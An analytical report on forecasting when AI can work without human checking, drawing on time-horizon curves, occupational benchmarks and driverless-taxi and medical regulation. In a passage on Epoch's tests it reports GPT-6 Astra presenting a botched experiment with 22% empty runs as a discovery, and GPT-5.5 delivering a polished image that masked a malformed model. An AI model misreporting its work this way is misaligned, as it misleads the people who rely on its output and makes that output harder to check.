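An accounting firm that needs 98% reliability on one-hour jobs could stop checking the work if the top row is right, but would be far from that point if the bottom row is. The data don't show which row is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the log-logistic for another seven. The two curves nearly coincide at success rates between 20% and 80%, where most of the information lies, and separate outside that range. Ord reports that in Hamilton's fits, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under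 the Weibull curve as under the log-logistic. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but considers the 99% horizon deeply uncertain.

The Weibull curve may also be unreliable for very short tasks. With the human κ of 0.37, a person with a 40-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take less than two seconds, which is hard to believe of skilled professionals. Even the 50% horizons depend on the method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and that results are becoming more sensitive to such choices as models complete most of the tasks. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at failure rates near 0.01%. Employers already have that many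 records for common short tasks such as refund replies, so they may find out which curve fits before researchers do.

The choice of curve also affects how fast an occupation changes over. With a constant hazard rate, failures on short tasks halve each time the horizon doubles, or every 3.6 months at the current pace. With κ at 0.6, halving them takes 1.7 doublings of the horizon, or six months. If the error rates that an occupation's firms tolerate span a factor of 100, the changeover takes 1.6 years in the first case and 2.7 years in the second. Only the first counts as sudden by the standard used here.

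### Why step counts and human minutes disagree

Findings on how the risk of failure changes during a long task are easier to reconcile than they look. Khanal and colleagues found that success falls faster than compounding predicts, while Hamilton and Ord found a hazard rate that declines during a task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) supports Khanal and colleagues, reporting that the hazard rate per step accelerates and that self-directed agents can collapse in as few as sixteen steps.

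Part of the difference comes from how task length is measured. In Khanal and colleagues' clearest example, the model Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of long ones. They treated the long tasks as four times as long, so compounding predicts 33% success, and the model seemed to decline too fast. In human time, the long tasks take at least 30 minutes and the short ones at most five, so they are at least six times as long. Compounding then predicts 19% or less, and the model did slightly better than that. The number of agent steps per minute of human time can also vary by kind of work. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes took an agent only four to eight actions, while software tasks of the same length took 15 to 25.

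Differences between tasks can also make the hazard rate appear to fall when it doesn't. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for the AI, with a half-life of 100 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Success is 75% on one-hour tasks, 52% on four-hour tasks and 47% on eight-hour tasks. The curve flattens because the AI fails nearly all the hard tasks that take four hours or more, although the hazard rate within each task is constant. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that METR's curves can't distinguish this effect from a hazard rate that really falls, because they compare different tasks and don't follow the agent through one.

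The definition of the hazard rate explains some of the rest, because it counts only the chance of a first failure. An agent can get steadily worse after a mistake, as in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, but this doesn't affect a curve that scores the attempt as failed at the first mistake. The bug chains fit this explanation, since success on single bugs fell sharply but success on whole chains barely changed.

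A better test would lengthen the same task and change nothing else. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did something like this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, with more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They added steps to existing tasks or joined several tasks together. Success dropped at very different lengths in the four settings. A simulated robot could reliably move one coloured cube but failed completely when the task had three steps in a row, while web agents handled three steps well. Planning and memory errors became dominant as tasks grew, although another AI model classified most of the errors. Joined tasks also require the agent to keep track of several goals, so even this design changes more than length.

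The reason the hazard rate falls matters to a forecaster. If it falls because some tasks are easier than others, a firm can start by dropping checks on the easy ones, as with the routine expense reports. If it falls within each task, failures are concentrated at the beginning, and a quick check of the agent's plan and first few steps would catch most of them. Either approach would be cheaper than reviewing everything, and a firm could find out which applies by recording where in each job its AI first goes wrong.

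### What stops errors from accumulating

Errors compound only when they carry over from one step to the next. An agent with a 1% chance of error on each step completes 100 steps without error 37% of the time. If a test after each step catches every error and the agent makes a single independent retry, the error rate per step falls to 0.01% and success rises to 99%. If the test misses one error in ten, success reaches only 90%, so the quality of the test limits how much retries can help. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which a judge disagreed with the automatic tests inherited from software projects on 32.4% of results, compared with 1.4% for tests written by hand.

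Asking the AI to check its own work is a weaker substitute for an outside check. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without some outside check. Sinha and colleagues found that prompting models to verify their answers didn't fully remove self-conditioning either. In Deng and colleagues' milestones, the agents that kept projects going longest explored the existing code and ran tests regularly.

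Another method is to give the agent a fresh start, with a summary or the current state of the work in place of its full history. In Jin and colleagues' study, losing the history did little harm. Agents that kept the conversation from earlier bugs fixed 36.9% of bugs, compared with 36.5% for agents that started a new conversation. Khanal and colleagues found that a notepad for storing observations either lowered or made no difference to the long-task scores of all ten models they tested. But a fresh start doesn't remove errors already in the work. Jin and colleagues' agents still had to work on the code they had damaged, just as a bookkeeping agent would inherit last month's misposted invoices.

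Voting among several copies of the AI helps if the copies make different mistakes. But copies of the same model tend to fail on the same tasks, as in METR's repeated runs, and a majority vote can't fix a mistake that most of the copies make. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-4o completed 61% of a retailer's customer service tasks on a single try, and 25% of them in all eight tries. If the tries had been independent, it would have completed 2% of the tasks all eight times.

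Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, combined these methods on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. An AI that got 99.9% of moves right would make its first mistake after about a thousand moves, on average.

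The system assigned every move to a new copy of GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model. Each copy received only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it returned one move and the new position. Several copies answered the same question until one answer led every other by three votes. If one answer in a thousand is wrong, and the errors are independent, a wrong answer wins the vote about once in a billion moves. The system also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because they were more likely to be wrong. It made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

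Voting worked much better here than for Sinha and colleagues, who found that a majority vote barely increased the number of steps a model could complete in a turn. This is probably because their models voted only after many steps, when each copy had had many chances to go wrong. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed for voting grows exponentially with the number of steps between votes. If the models vote after every step, the margin by which the winning answer must lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so a much longer task needs little more computation per step.

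The puzzle was an unusually favourable case. The researchers supplied the strategy, every move was the same kind of step, and a copy needed only a few lines of information to make each one. They also knew every right answer, so they could measure the error rate before starting. A short computer program could have solved the puzzle. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting because the copies kept making mistakes on it. If the copies gave a particular wrong answer more often than the right one at any step, voting would almost certainly fail. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested how well AI carries out a plan, and they leave harder steps, such as making the plan, for later work.

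Some office work comes close to these conditions. Payroll breaks down into hours, gross pay, tax and deductions for each employee, and software can check each figure against a rule before the next step uses it. A payroll firm could reach its required reliability with today's models by redesigning the process, years before METR's curve predicts. Advising a client on whether they can afford to hire someone does not break down into small steps that can be checked this way, and several copies of an AI could all make the same bad assumption about next year's sales.

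## Tests on work from many occupations

Most occupations combine work like payroll with work like business advice, so tests on software tasks can't show how AI will perform in the rest of the economy. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test so far, with tasks from nearly the whole range of American occupations and more than 60,000 ratings by people who had done the work.

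Workers could see AI improve in two ways. In a "crashing wave", AI abruptly gets better at a narrow set of tasks. It might quickly go from failing nearly all three-hour tasks to finishing nearly all of them, while still failing at week-long tasks. In a "rising tide", it gets steadily better at tasks of every length. Which one happens depends on how steeply AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If it falls steeply, a small improvement lets AI finish most tasks within a range of lengths that it used to fail, but if it hardly falls, the same improvement raises the success rate by a few percentage points at every length.

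### Rating 12,000 pieces of work

Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to pick out tasks from the O\*NET descriptions where a language model could save at least a tenth of the worker's time. For 6,648 of these tasks they collected one or two concrete examples, 12,078 in all, each with the information needed to do the work. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each example in at most 700 words. People with experience in the job then scored each answer by how a manager would judge it.

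| Score | Meaning | Share of answers at or above the lowest score in the row |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Mostly or wholly needs redoing | 100% |
| 4–6 | Useful after a person edits it | Not reported here |
| 7 | Usable as it is, meets the minimum | 60% |
| 8 | Usable as it is, as good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| 9 | Usable as it is, better than an average worker's | 27% |

The share of answers scoring 7 or more fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when a task took a person ten times as long. Newer models beat older ones by about the same margin on short and long tasks, but larger models beat smaller ones of the same age mainly on short tasks.

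Progress was also steady. The best models of mid-2024 succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and the best models of late 2025 succeeded on more than 70%. The odds of success therefore grew by a little over 40% a year. At that rate, the success rate would take about twelve years to rise from 10% to 90%, compared with 28 months on METR's curve for software.

In the study, the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, compared with METR's 3.6 months. The faster doubling is mostly a result of the flat curve. When success barely depends on task length, raising the curve by a single point greatly increases the length at which it crosses 60%. Mertens and colleagues warn about this themselves and prefer to measure progress by success rates. Their doubling time is not evidence of a coming jump.

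### Why the curve is so flat

METR's data give a much steeper curve. When Mertens and colleagues refitted those data with their own method, a tenfold increase in task length cut the odds of success by about two-thirds, compared with about a quarter in their own data. They checked several possible explanations for the gap. Leaving out METR's tasks that take seconds, which AI nearly always gets right, hardly changed the slope. Their own curve would be flattened by mistakes in the raters' estimates of task length, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the gap. Pooling many models could also flatten it, but the curves for single models were about as flat.

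The remaining explanation, which they favour, is the work itself. In their model, the slope reflects how many steps depend on one another. A bug early in a program can ruin everything after it. A staff handbook takes much longer to write than a memo, but page seven doesn't depend on page three, and a manager may accept it despite a weak paragraph.

The study's design probably also flattened the curve. The engineering and architecture tasks took people 21 hours on average, far longer than it takes to write 700 words. Much of that time presumably goes to collecting measurements, talking to clients and opening files, and the prompts already included the results of that work. Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit should have hurt performance on long tasks, which would make the curve steeper, and that 84% of answers stayed under 600 words. But if the prompt removes the hard part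 of a long task, the AI is effectively doing a short task.

Inconsistent raters would have a similar effect. Suppose AI truly succeeds on 90% of short tasks and 10% of long ones, and raters misjudge one answer in five at random. The measured rates would be 74% and 26%. Mertens and colleagues doubt that such noise changes much, but it is hard to rule out when experts judge open-ended answers.

### Whether minimally sufficient work can go out unchecked

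Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, AI will do 88% to 97% of these tasks at minimally sufficient quality by 2030, depending on task length. The range is 85% to 96% for average-worker quality and 78% to 91% for better-than-average quality. They consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

Under the break-even rule, an AI with an 88% success rate is usually not close to replacing a worker. With the accounting firm's $8 review, its work can go unchecked only where an error costs less than $83. At 97%, the limit is $333. If the study's trend continues, success on tasks of an hour and a half would pass the 98% required for expense reports around 2034, and the 99.98% required for tax filings around 2047. A logistic curve is not reliable that far into its tail, but the dates show how much improvement is still needed after 90%.

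A score of 7 means that an experienced person read the answer and thought a manager would accept it. An answer can read well and still contain a wrong figure that a reader would catch only by checking the source documents, so some of the 60% would have caused trouble later. But people make mistakes too, and a firm that accepts a 5% error rate from them may accept the same rate from a machine that costs far less, as long as checking the work would cost more than it saved.

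The odds of failure in this study halve about every two years. At that rate, by the earlier formula, an occupation whose tolerable error rates vary 100-fold would take over ten years to move from AI assistance to autonomous AI work. Mertens and colleagues similarly think governments have several years to prepare. However, their data end in the third quarter of 2025 and cover single written answers, not agents working with files and software.

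### Tests of finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test built at OpenAI, compares AI with professionals on whole deliverables such as spreadsheets, slides and legal documents. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and others in the same occupation compared the AI's version with a human one without knowing which was which. The work of the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, was rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Two months later OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2.

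GDPval's public set has 220 tasks, or five per occupation, which is too few to rank occupations precisely. A model that matches the professional half the time would usually score between 20% and 80% on five tasks, and a single task moves the score by 20 points. Only large differences between occupations mean much, and differences between groups of occupations are more reliable than those between single ones.

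*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, made up of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including architecture, animation, audio, product design and data analysis. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI, which built the test with the Center for AI Safety. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. GPT-5.2, which had matched professionals in 70.9% of GDPval's comparisons, also passed on 2.5%.

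The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result by July 2026 was 15.8%, from Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The odds of success had risen about sevenfold in under nine months. If that continued, the success rate would go from 10% to 90% in about a year and a half, which is much closer to METR's pace than to the twelve years implied by Mertens and colleagues.

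Some of the rise came from better equipment. The July agents could operate more than 30 professional programs, had up to 24 hours per project, and worked with a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 a project, three times the usual amount and not much below the $200 a client typically paid. The starting point was only six projects out of 240, so its error bars are wide. But these factors can't fully explain a pace eight times that of the written-answer study, and part of the gap probably reflects faster progress in agents since late 2025.

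In both tests, success did not fall as tasks took people longer. On the freelance projects, if anything, it rose slightly. Some tasks that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game, were too hard for every model, while the agents finished in minutes some digital art and code that would take a person hours. These projects had no word limit and came with all their files, so the flat curve in the study by Mertens and colleagues is probably not just a product of its design. But the freelance results also show that a flat curve doesn't guarantee slow progress, because success can climb quickly on tasks of all lengths at once.

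Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of experiments. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt with no human help. Epoch then marked the work against the requirements it sets for its staff.

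*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average in October. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task. In a trial the previous February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho had also seen AI fail all the tasks he gave it from his own job, though he expected that to change by 2030. Hong's November test, with newer models, had the same result.

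### One model, several verdicts

GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's scores on hard mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists it among the models tested on 122 long professional tasks from 55 sub-industries.

| Test | What counts as success | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Solving the puzzle | 99.9% |
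| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The right answer to a hard mathematics problem | 98% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Passing a professional task outright | 42.6% |
| Epoch AI's own work | Meeting every requirement for staff work | No task; 65% of requirements on average |

A forecast based only on the first two rows would put the switch within months, while one based only on the last might put it many years away. The choice of tasks explains much of the difference. A mathematics problem states everything the solver needs and has one right answer, while an Epoch researcher has to work out what is worth asking. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, show how much the choice of tasks alone can affect scores. They deliberately chose the most valuable fields for advanced AI, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and left out government, property and insurance. The best score was 12%. They consider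 it a mistake to choose tasks by share of the economy, as GDPval does. Their approach makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but someone forecasting a change in insurance work needs insurance tasks.

Even tests that sample ordinary work use tasks that are tidier than the work itself, because someone has already turned the client's problem into a brief. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test. They concluded that high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole profession, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained.

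A test's pass mark matters as much as its tasks. Suppose a report must meet ten requirements. An AI that meets each one 65% of the time, independently, will produce a perfect report about 1% of the time. If it improves to 93% on each, its average score rises by 28 points, but its share of perfect reports rises from 1% to 48%. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's average score on Agents' Last Exam was 73.1%, but it passed only 42.6% of tasks. So a firm watching average scores would see steady improvement, while the number of tasks it could stop checking might stay near zero and then rise quickly. Real requirements aren't independent or equally hard, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the models are meeting the easy ones first. If so, the last third of the requirements could take much longer to meet than the first two thirds.

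Epoch's standard may be a little harsh for comparing AI with people, because a new employee can ask questions and usually gets comments on a first draft. But it is the right standard for autonomous use, where nobody is there to comment.

GDPval counts a narrow loss to the professional the same as a disastrous failure. Suppose one AI's work is always slightly worse than a person's, while another AI beats the person 97 times in 100 but makes a $5,000 mistake the other three times. The second would score much higher, but its mistakes would cost the firm an average of $150 a job. An employer who can't check every case might well prefer the first.

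A quick check would miss some of the failures in these tests. In Epoch's test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on answer length, so 22% of runs returned nothing, and it then presented this as a discovery about the models it was testing. In a freelance architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but a client would have to open the actual 3D model to notice that it was malformed.

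Using AI to check the work doesn't yet solve this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files and compared them as a client would, and tuned it to agree with people on older models. It was far too generous to newer models, which are the ones a firm would be considering trusting. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models in about the right order, so it can track progress, but a firm that relied on it to decide when people could stop checking would stop far too early.

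### Which occupations come first

Mertens and colleagues report success rates for 22 groups of occupations, ranging from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. At the pace of improvement in their data, closing that gap would take a little over two years. Going from the reliability needed for expense reports to that needed for tax filings would take about thirteen. If those figures are even roughly right, differences in how serious mistakes are affect when AI can work autonomously in an occupation far more than differences in what AI can do.

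The ranking can mislead. Installation and repair rank first only because the study left out physical work, so their score covers a mechanic's paperwork but not the repairs. A forecaster has to weight tasks by how central they are to the job. The score comes much closer to measuring the occupation for office and administrative support, where AI's success rate was 63.9% and most of the core work is text.

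Outside software, task length also won't predict the order in which AI becomes an autonomous worker in different occupations. The models Epoch tested did well on coding and data analysis, which have clear requirements, and badly on choosing experiments and interpreting results. Results on the freelance projects were also uneven, close to acceptable in some fields and far from it in others. Both patterns suggest that AI will work autonomously sooner in occupations made up of well-specified orders, even if each order takes days, than in those where the worker has to decide what the job is. Within one occupation, the well-specified tasks would switch first.

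Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks keeps the average score down, so anyone following the test should track how many tasks have been removed as well as the average score.

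## Driving and medicine, where permission sets the date

In some occupations, AI can't switch from assisting workers to working alone until a government permits it, however reliable the AI is. A company that wants to run taxis without drivers needs a state's permission, and in the United States a company whose software diagnoses disease needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Epoch AI, by contrast, didn't need anyone's permission to stop checking its charts. Even after permission, use can grow slowly, as it has with driverless taxis.

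### From safety driver to empty seat

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. For years an employee sat behind the wheel of every car, watching the road and ready to take over.

| Date | Step | Behind the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Selected members of the public start riding in the Phoenix suburbs | Safety driver |
| November 2017 | Waymo starts tests there with an empty driver's seat | Nobody |
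| December 2018 | A paid service opens in the same area | Safety driver in nearly all cars |
| October 2020 | Driverless rides open to the public there | Nobody |
| August 2023 | California lets Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour | Nobody |
| June 2024 | Anyone in San Francisco can ride | Nobody |
| August 2026 | Anyone in Dallas or Houston can ride | Nobody |
| September 2026 | Denver, San Diego and Tampa start admitting the public | Nobody |

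Waymo took almost three years in Phoenix to go from its first tests with an empty driver's seat to a driverless public service, but new cities now take months. In July 2026 the company announced that it would soon run driverless cars in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, at first only for employees. By early September it was gradually opening the service to the public in all three, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

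A single car goes from having a person supervise every mile to having no supervisor at all when the safety driver gets out. Across Waymo, weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, as eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports, and passed 400,000 by February 2026. The fleet had reached 4,488 cars by late November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

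*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives the best recent count of rides, based on state regulator data. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. More than half its cars were in the state, based on city figures from Bloomberg cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026). If cars elsewhere were as busy, Waymo gave about 600,000 rides a week nationally. The company expected to pass a million a week by the end of 2026, according to Quartz (2026).

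That is still a small part of the occupation. The Star's *Robotaxis could see ‘public backlash’ amid job loss fears, study says* (2026) reports that more than 800,000 Californians drive for ride-hailing services. If they averaged only ten rides a week each, Waymo would have about 4% of the state's rides, so the changeover, which starts at 10%, would not have begun. In San Francisco it had begun by November 2024, when the data firm YipitData estimated that Waymo had 22% of ride-hailing bookings within its service area there. That was fifteen months after California allowed paid driverless rides.

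How long the whole state would take depends on which growth rate continues. If the odds of a ride being driverless rise by 50% a year, the changeover would take about eleven years. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report that the company wants to grow its fleet fivefold in 14 months. At that pace the changeover would take just over three years, but this growth is only planned, and the first milestone was 8,000 cars by the end of 2026.

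### The people who still help

When Waymo's software can't resolve a situation, such as a blocked lane, it sends a query to a remote worker, whose advice it can accept or reject. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. They don't watch the cars continuously, so their job is exception handling and the driving counts as autonomous use.

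It is harder to find out how often the cars need help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies the office asked, including Waymo, refused to say. The California data give a partial answer. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote help in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. If the same rate had applied to the whole fleet in February, each worker on duty would have handled fewer than two stops an hour. The rate per mile didn't fall between the second and third quarters, so for now the number of stops is growing in proportion to the miles driven.

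Human help can also introduce errors. According to the senator's report, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. An employer who keeps people for the hard cases has to measure their error rate as well as the AI's.

### Permission comes in steps

In August 2026 California's regulator approved a larger service area for Waymo. The area the company reports on grew from five counties to 18, and the number of census tracts in it more than tripled. Demand grew much more slowly than the permitted area. Hubbard calculates that September rides were only 8% above April's peak, and that the cars drove nearly half their third-quarter miles without a passenger. In October the company added nearly 250 square miles across five of its service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250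 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

A regulator can also take permission away. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It was the second halt of the year. The first ran from May to the end of July, and weekly rides in California fell from 330,400 in April to about 288,000 in July and August.

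Fixes don't always settle safety questions either. Waymo said that in November 2025 it finished installing software to make its cars stop for school buses. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that federal regulators opened an inquiry a year later into whether the software worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

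Governments also differ in what they want. Lin, Dong and Tang (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Robotaxi Implementation in San Francisco and Wuhan*, compared Waymo with Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service run by the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo Go expanded faster and covered a larger area, and they conclude that government policy and support explain such differences better than technology does. Two cities are a small sample, but a forecaster who tracked only the quality of the driving software would have missed most of the difference between them.

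### What has happened to drivers

The clearest measurement comes from Wuhan, where Yu et al. collected more than 200,000 daily records of taxi drivers' income and compared how it changed with and without the arrival of robotaxis. Drivers' average daily income fell by 10.9%. The drivers also reported longer hours and more stress. The study covers only the short run, before drivers had much time to leave the job.

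American figures are less clear. Gridwise (2026), which tracks ride-hailing drivers' earnings, found that trips per hour fell by 5.3% in five cities with driverless taxis between early 2024 and late 2025, compared with 2.6% nationwide. Earlier Gridwise data, reported by The Rideshare Guy, showed hourly pay falling by 3.8% to 6.9% in a year in four of those cities and rising by 1% elsewhere. But by mid-2026 drivers in San Francisco, where driverless taxis are most common, were earning 16% more per quarter than two years before. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* attributes this to no single cause and warns that its comparison can't separate the effect of driverless taxis from other local factors. The ride-hailing companies had nearly halved the fee they kept from each San Francisco trip while riders paid the same, so competition from Waymo may have cost the companies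 more than the drivers. That could reverse once the companies need fewer drivers. In Los Angeles, Tidmarsh's *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (2026) reports that drivers have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived.

### Trucks

Driverless trucking has moved more slowly than driverless taxis, although long-distance trucking looks easier to automate because a truck can repeat one stretch of motorway all day. Aurora, a company based in Pittsburgh, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. Texas required no special permit at the time, while California didn't allow driverless heavy trucks at all. Suppliers can withhold permission too. Within weeks of the launch, the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, asked for a person in the driver's seat, and Aurora put one there. The person was an observer and wasn't meant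 to drive, but Aurora had to pay a wage again.

Old rules can also assume that a person is present. American law requires the driver of a broken-down truck to set out warning triangles on the road, which is impossible when no one is in the cab. Regulators refused Aurora an exemption in December 2024, then allowed flashing lights on the cab instead under a temporary waiver in October 2025. The company Kodiak runs driverless trucks for an oilfield supplier on private roads in the Permian Basin, where far fewer rules of this kind apply.

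### A diagnosis with no doctor

The FDA authorised the first autonomous diagnostic system, IDx-DR, on 11 April 2018. It detects diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or coming back in 12 months, without a clinician reading the images.

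Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the software on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, against targets set in advance with the FDA. It had to detect at least 85% of people with more than mild disease and clear at least 82.5% of the others. Among the 819 patients with usable results, it detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. It missed one case in eight, and 4% of the patients it cleared had the disease. An accounting firm would not accept that error rate for expense reports, but the FDA's targets reflected what patients would otherwise have had. Many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, so the realistic alternative was often no examination, and the software gets another chance to catch a missed case a year later.

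Few clinics used the test after it was authorised. A separate billing code took effect only in January 2021, almost three years later. A year after that, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, set a national price of around $45. Wu and colleagues (2023) found 15,097 claims for this kind of test up to June 2023 in a database of 11 billion American insurance claims. Even if the database caught only a tenth of the tests, fewer than one in 200 of the about 38 million Americans with diabetes had taken one.

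The price may explain part of this. In an invented example, a clinic spends $15,000 on a camera, receives $45 per test and pays $25 of that to the software company. It needs 750 tests to recover the cost of the camera, and a small clinic might not have 750 patients with diabetes. The FDA had decided the software was good enough, but thousands of clinics still had to decide whether to buy it, as with the small firms in the model by Li and colleagues.

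### X-rays that no radiologist reads

Autonomous use of AI in radiology has started with the easiest cases, although a well-known 2016 forecast predicted the end of the field within a few years. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022. It writes reports for chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence and sends all others to a radiologist.

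Plesner and colleagues (2023) estimated how much work this would save, using chest X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, while the radiologists' original reports had picked up 72% of them. This caution meant it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images, so it could have removed 7.8% of the hospitals' chest X-rays from the radiologists' work.

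The software's error rate should be measured over the images it would have signed off. There were 130 of these, 120 normal and ten with abnormalities it missed, so about one in thirteen of its unread reports would have been wrong. Nearly all of the ten were minor, and the software missed only one of the 617 images with a critical finding. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a regulator counts every missed abnormality or only the dangerous ones.

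European certification lets a company sell the product, but countries have their own rules on who must read an image. Britain's radiation regulations, for example, require a trained person to evaluate each one, so a hospital there could buy the software and still have to pay a radiologist.

### Prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor. A state office that can suspend particular rules for a company during a trial did so for Doctronic, a health start-up. Patients answer questions online and pay $4 a renewal. The program covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions and excludes injections, controlled painkillers and drugs for attention disorders.

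Doctronic told the state that its AI chose the same treatment as doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. This is indirect evidence about renewals, because treating a new complaint is a different task from renewing a prescription. Agreeing with a doctor also doesn't guarantee that the treatment is right. The scheme moves from supervised to autonomous use one drug class at a time, with doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each class before the AI can issue them alone.

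### How long a clean record has to be

Regulators in all these cases turn a gradually improving performance record into a yes-or-no decision. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a clean record. If a system fails with probability q in each case, the chance of no failure in n cases is (1 − q)ⁿ, or about e^(−nq) when q is small. That chance drops to 5% when nq = ln 20, or about 3. So after n cases without a failure, a regulator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. The earlier figure of 150 error-free expense reports comes from this rule, since 3/150 is 2%.

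Utah's 250 reviews, if all were clean, would show a failure rate below 1.2%. A system that made a harmful mistake in one in 200 renewals would still have a 29% chance of passing. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean renewals.

For driving, the amount of evidence depends on the kind of crash. The first two rates for human drivers below are the ones Waymo uses for its operating areas, and the last comes from *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

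| Crash | Rate with people driving | Miles without one needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million |
| Death | 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles | 214 to 273 million |

California allowed paid driverless rides across San Francisco in August 2023. Waymo had passed its first million driverless miles the previous winter, with two collisions serious enough to report to the police, according to Waymo (2023), and it reached about 7 million that autumn. That was enough to compare rates of ordinary injuries. Even with no serious injuries, it was only about half the mileage needed to draw conclusions about them, and a few per cent of the mileage needed for deaths. The regulators must have relied on other evidence, such as tests, simulations and minor collisions. A forecaster who assumed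 they would wait for statistical proof on deaths would have predicted a date at least two years too late.

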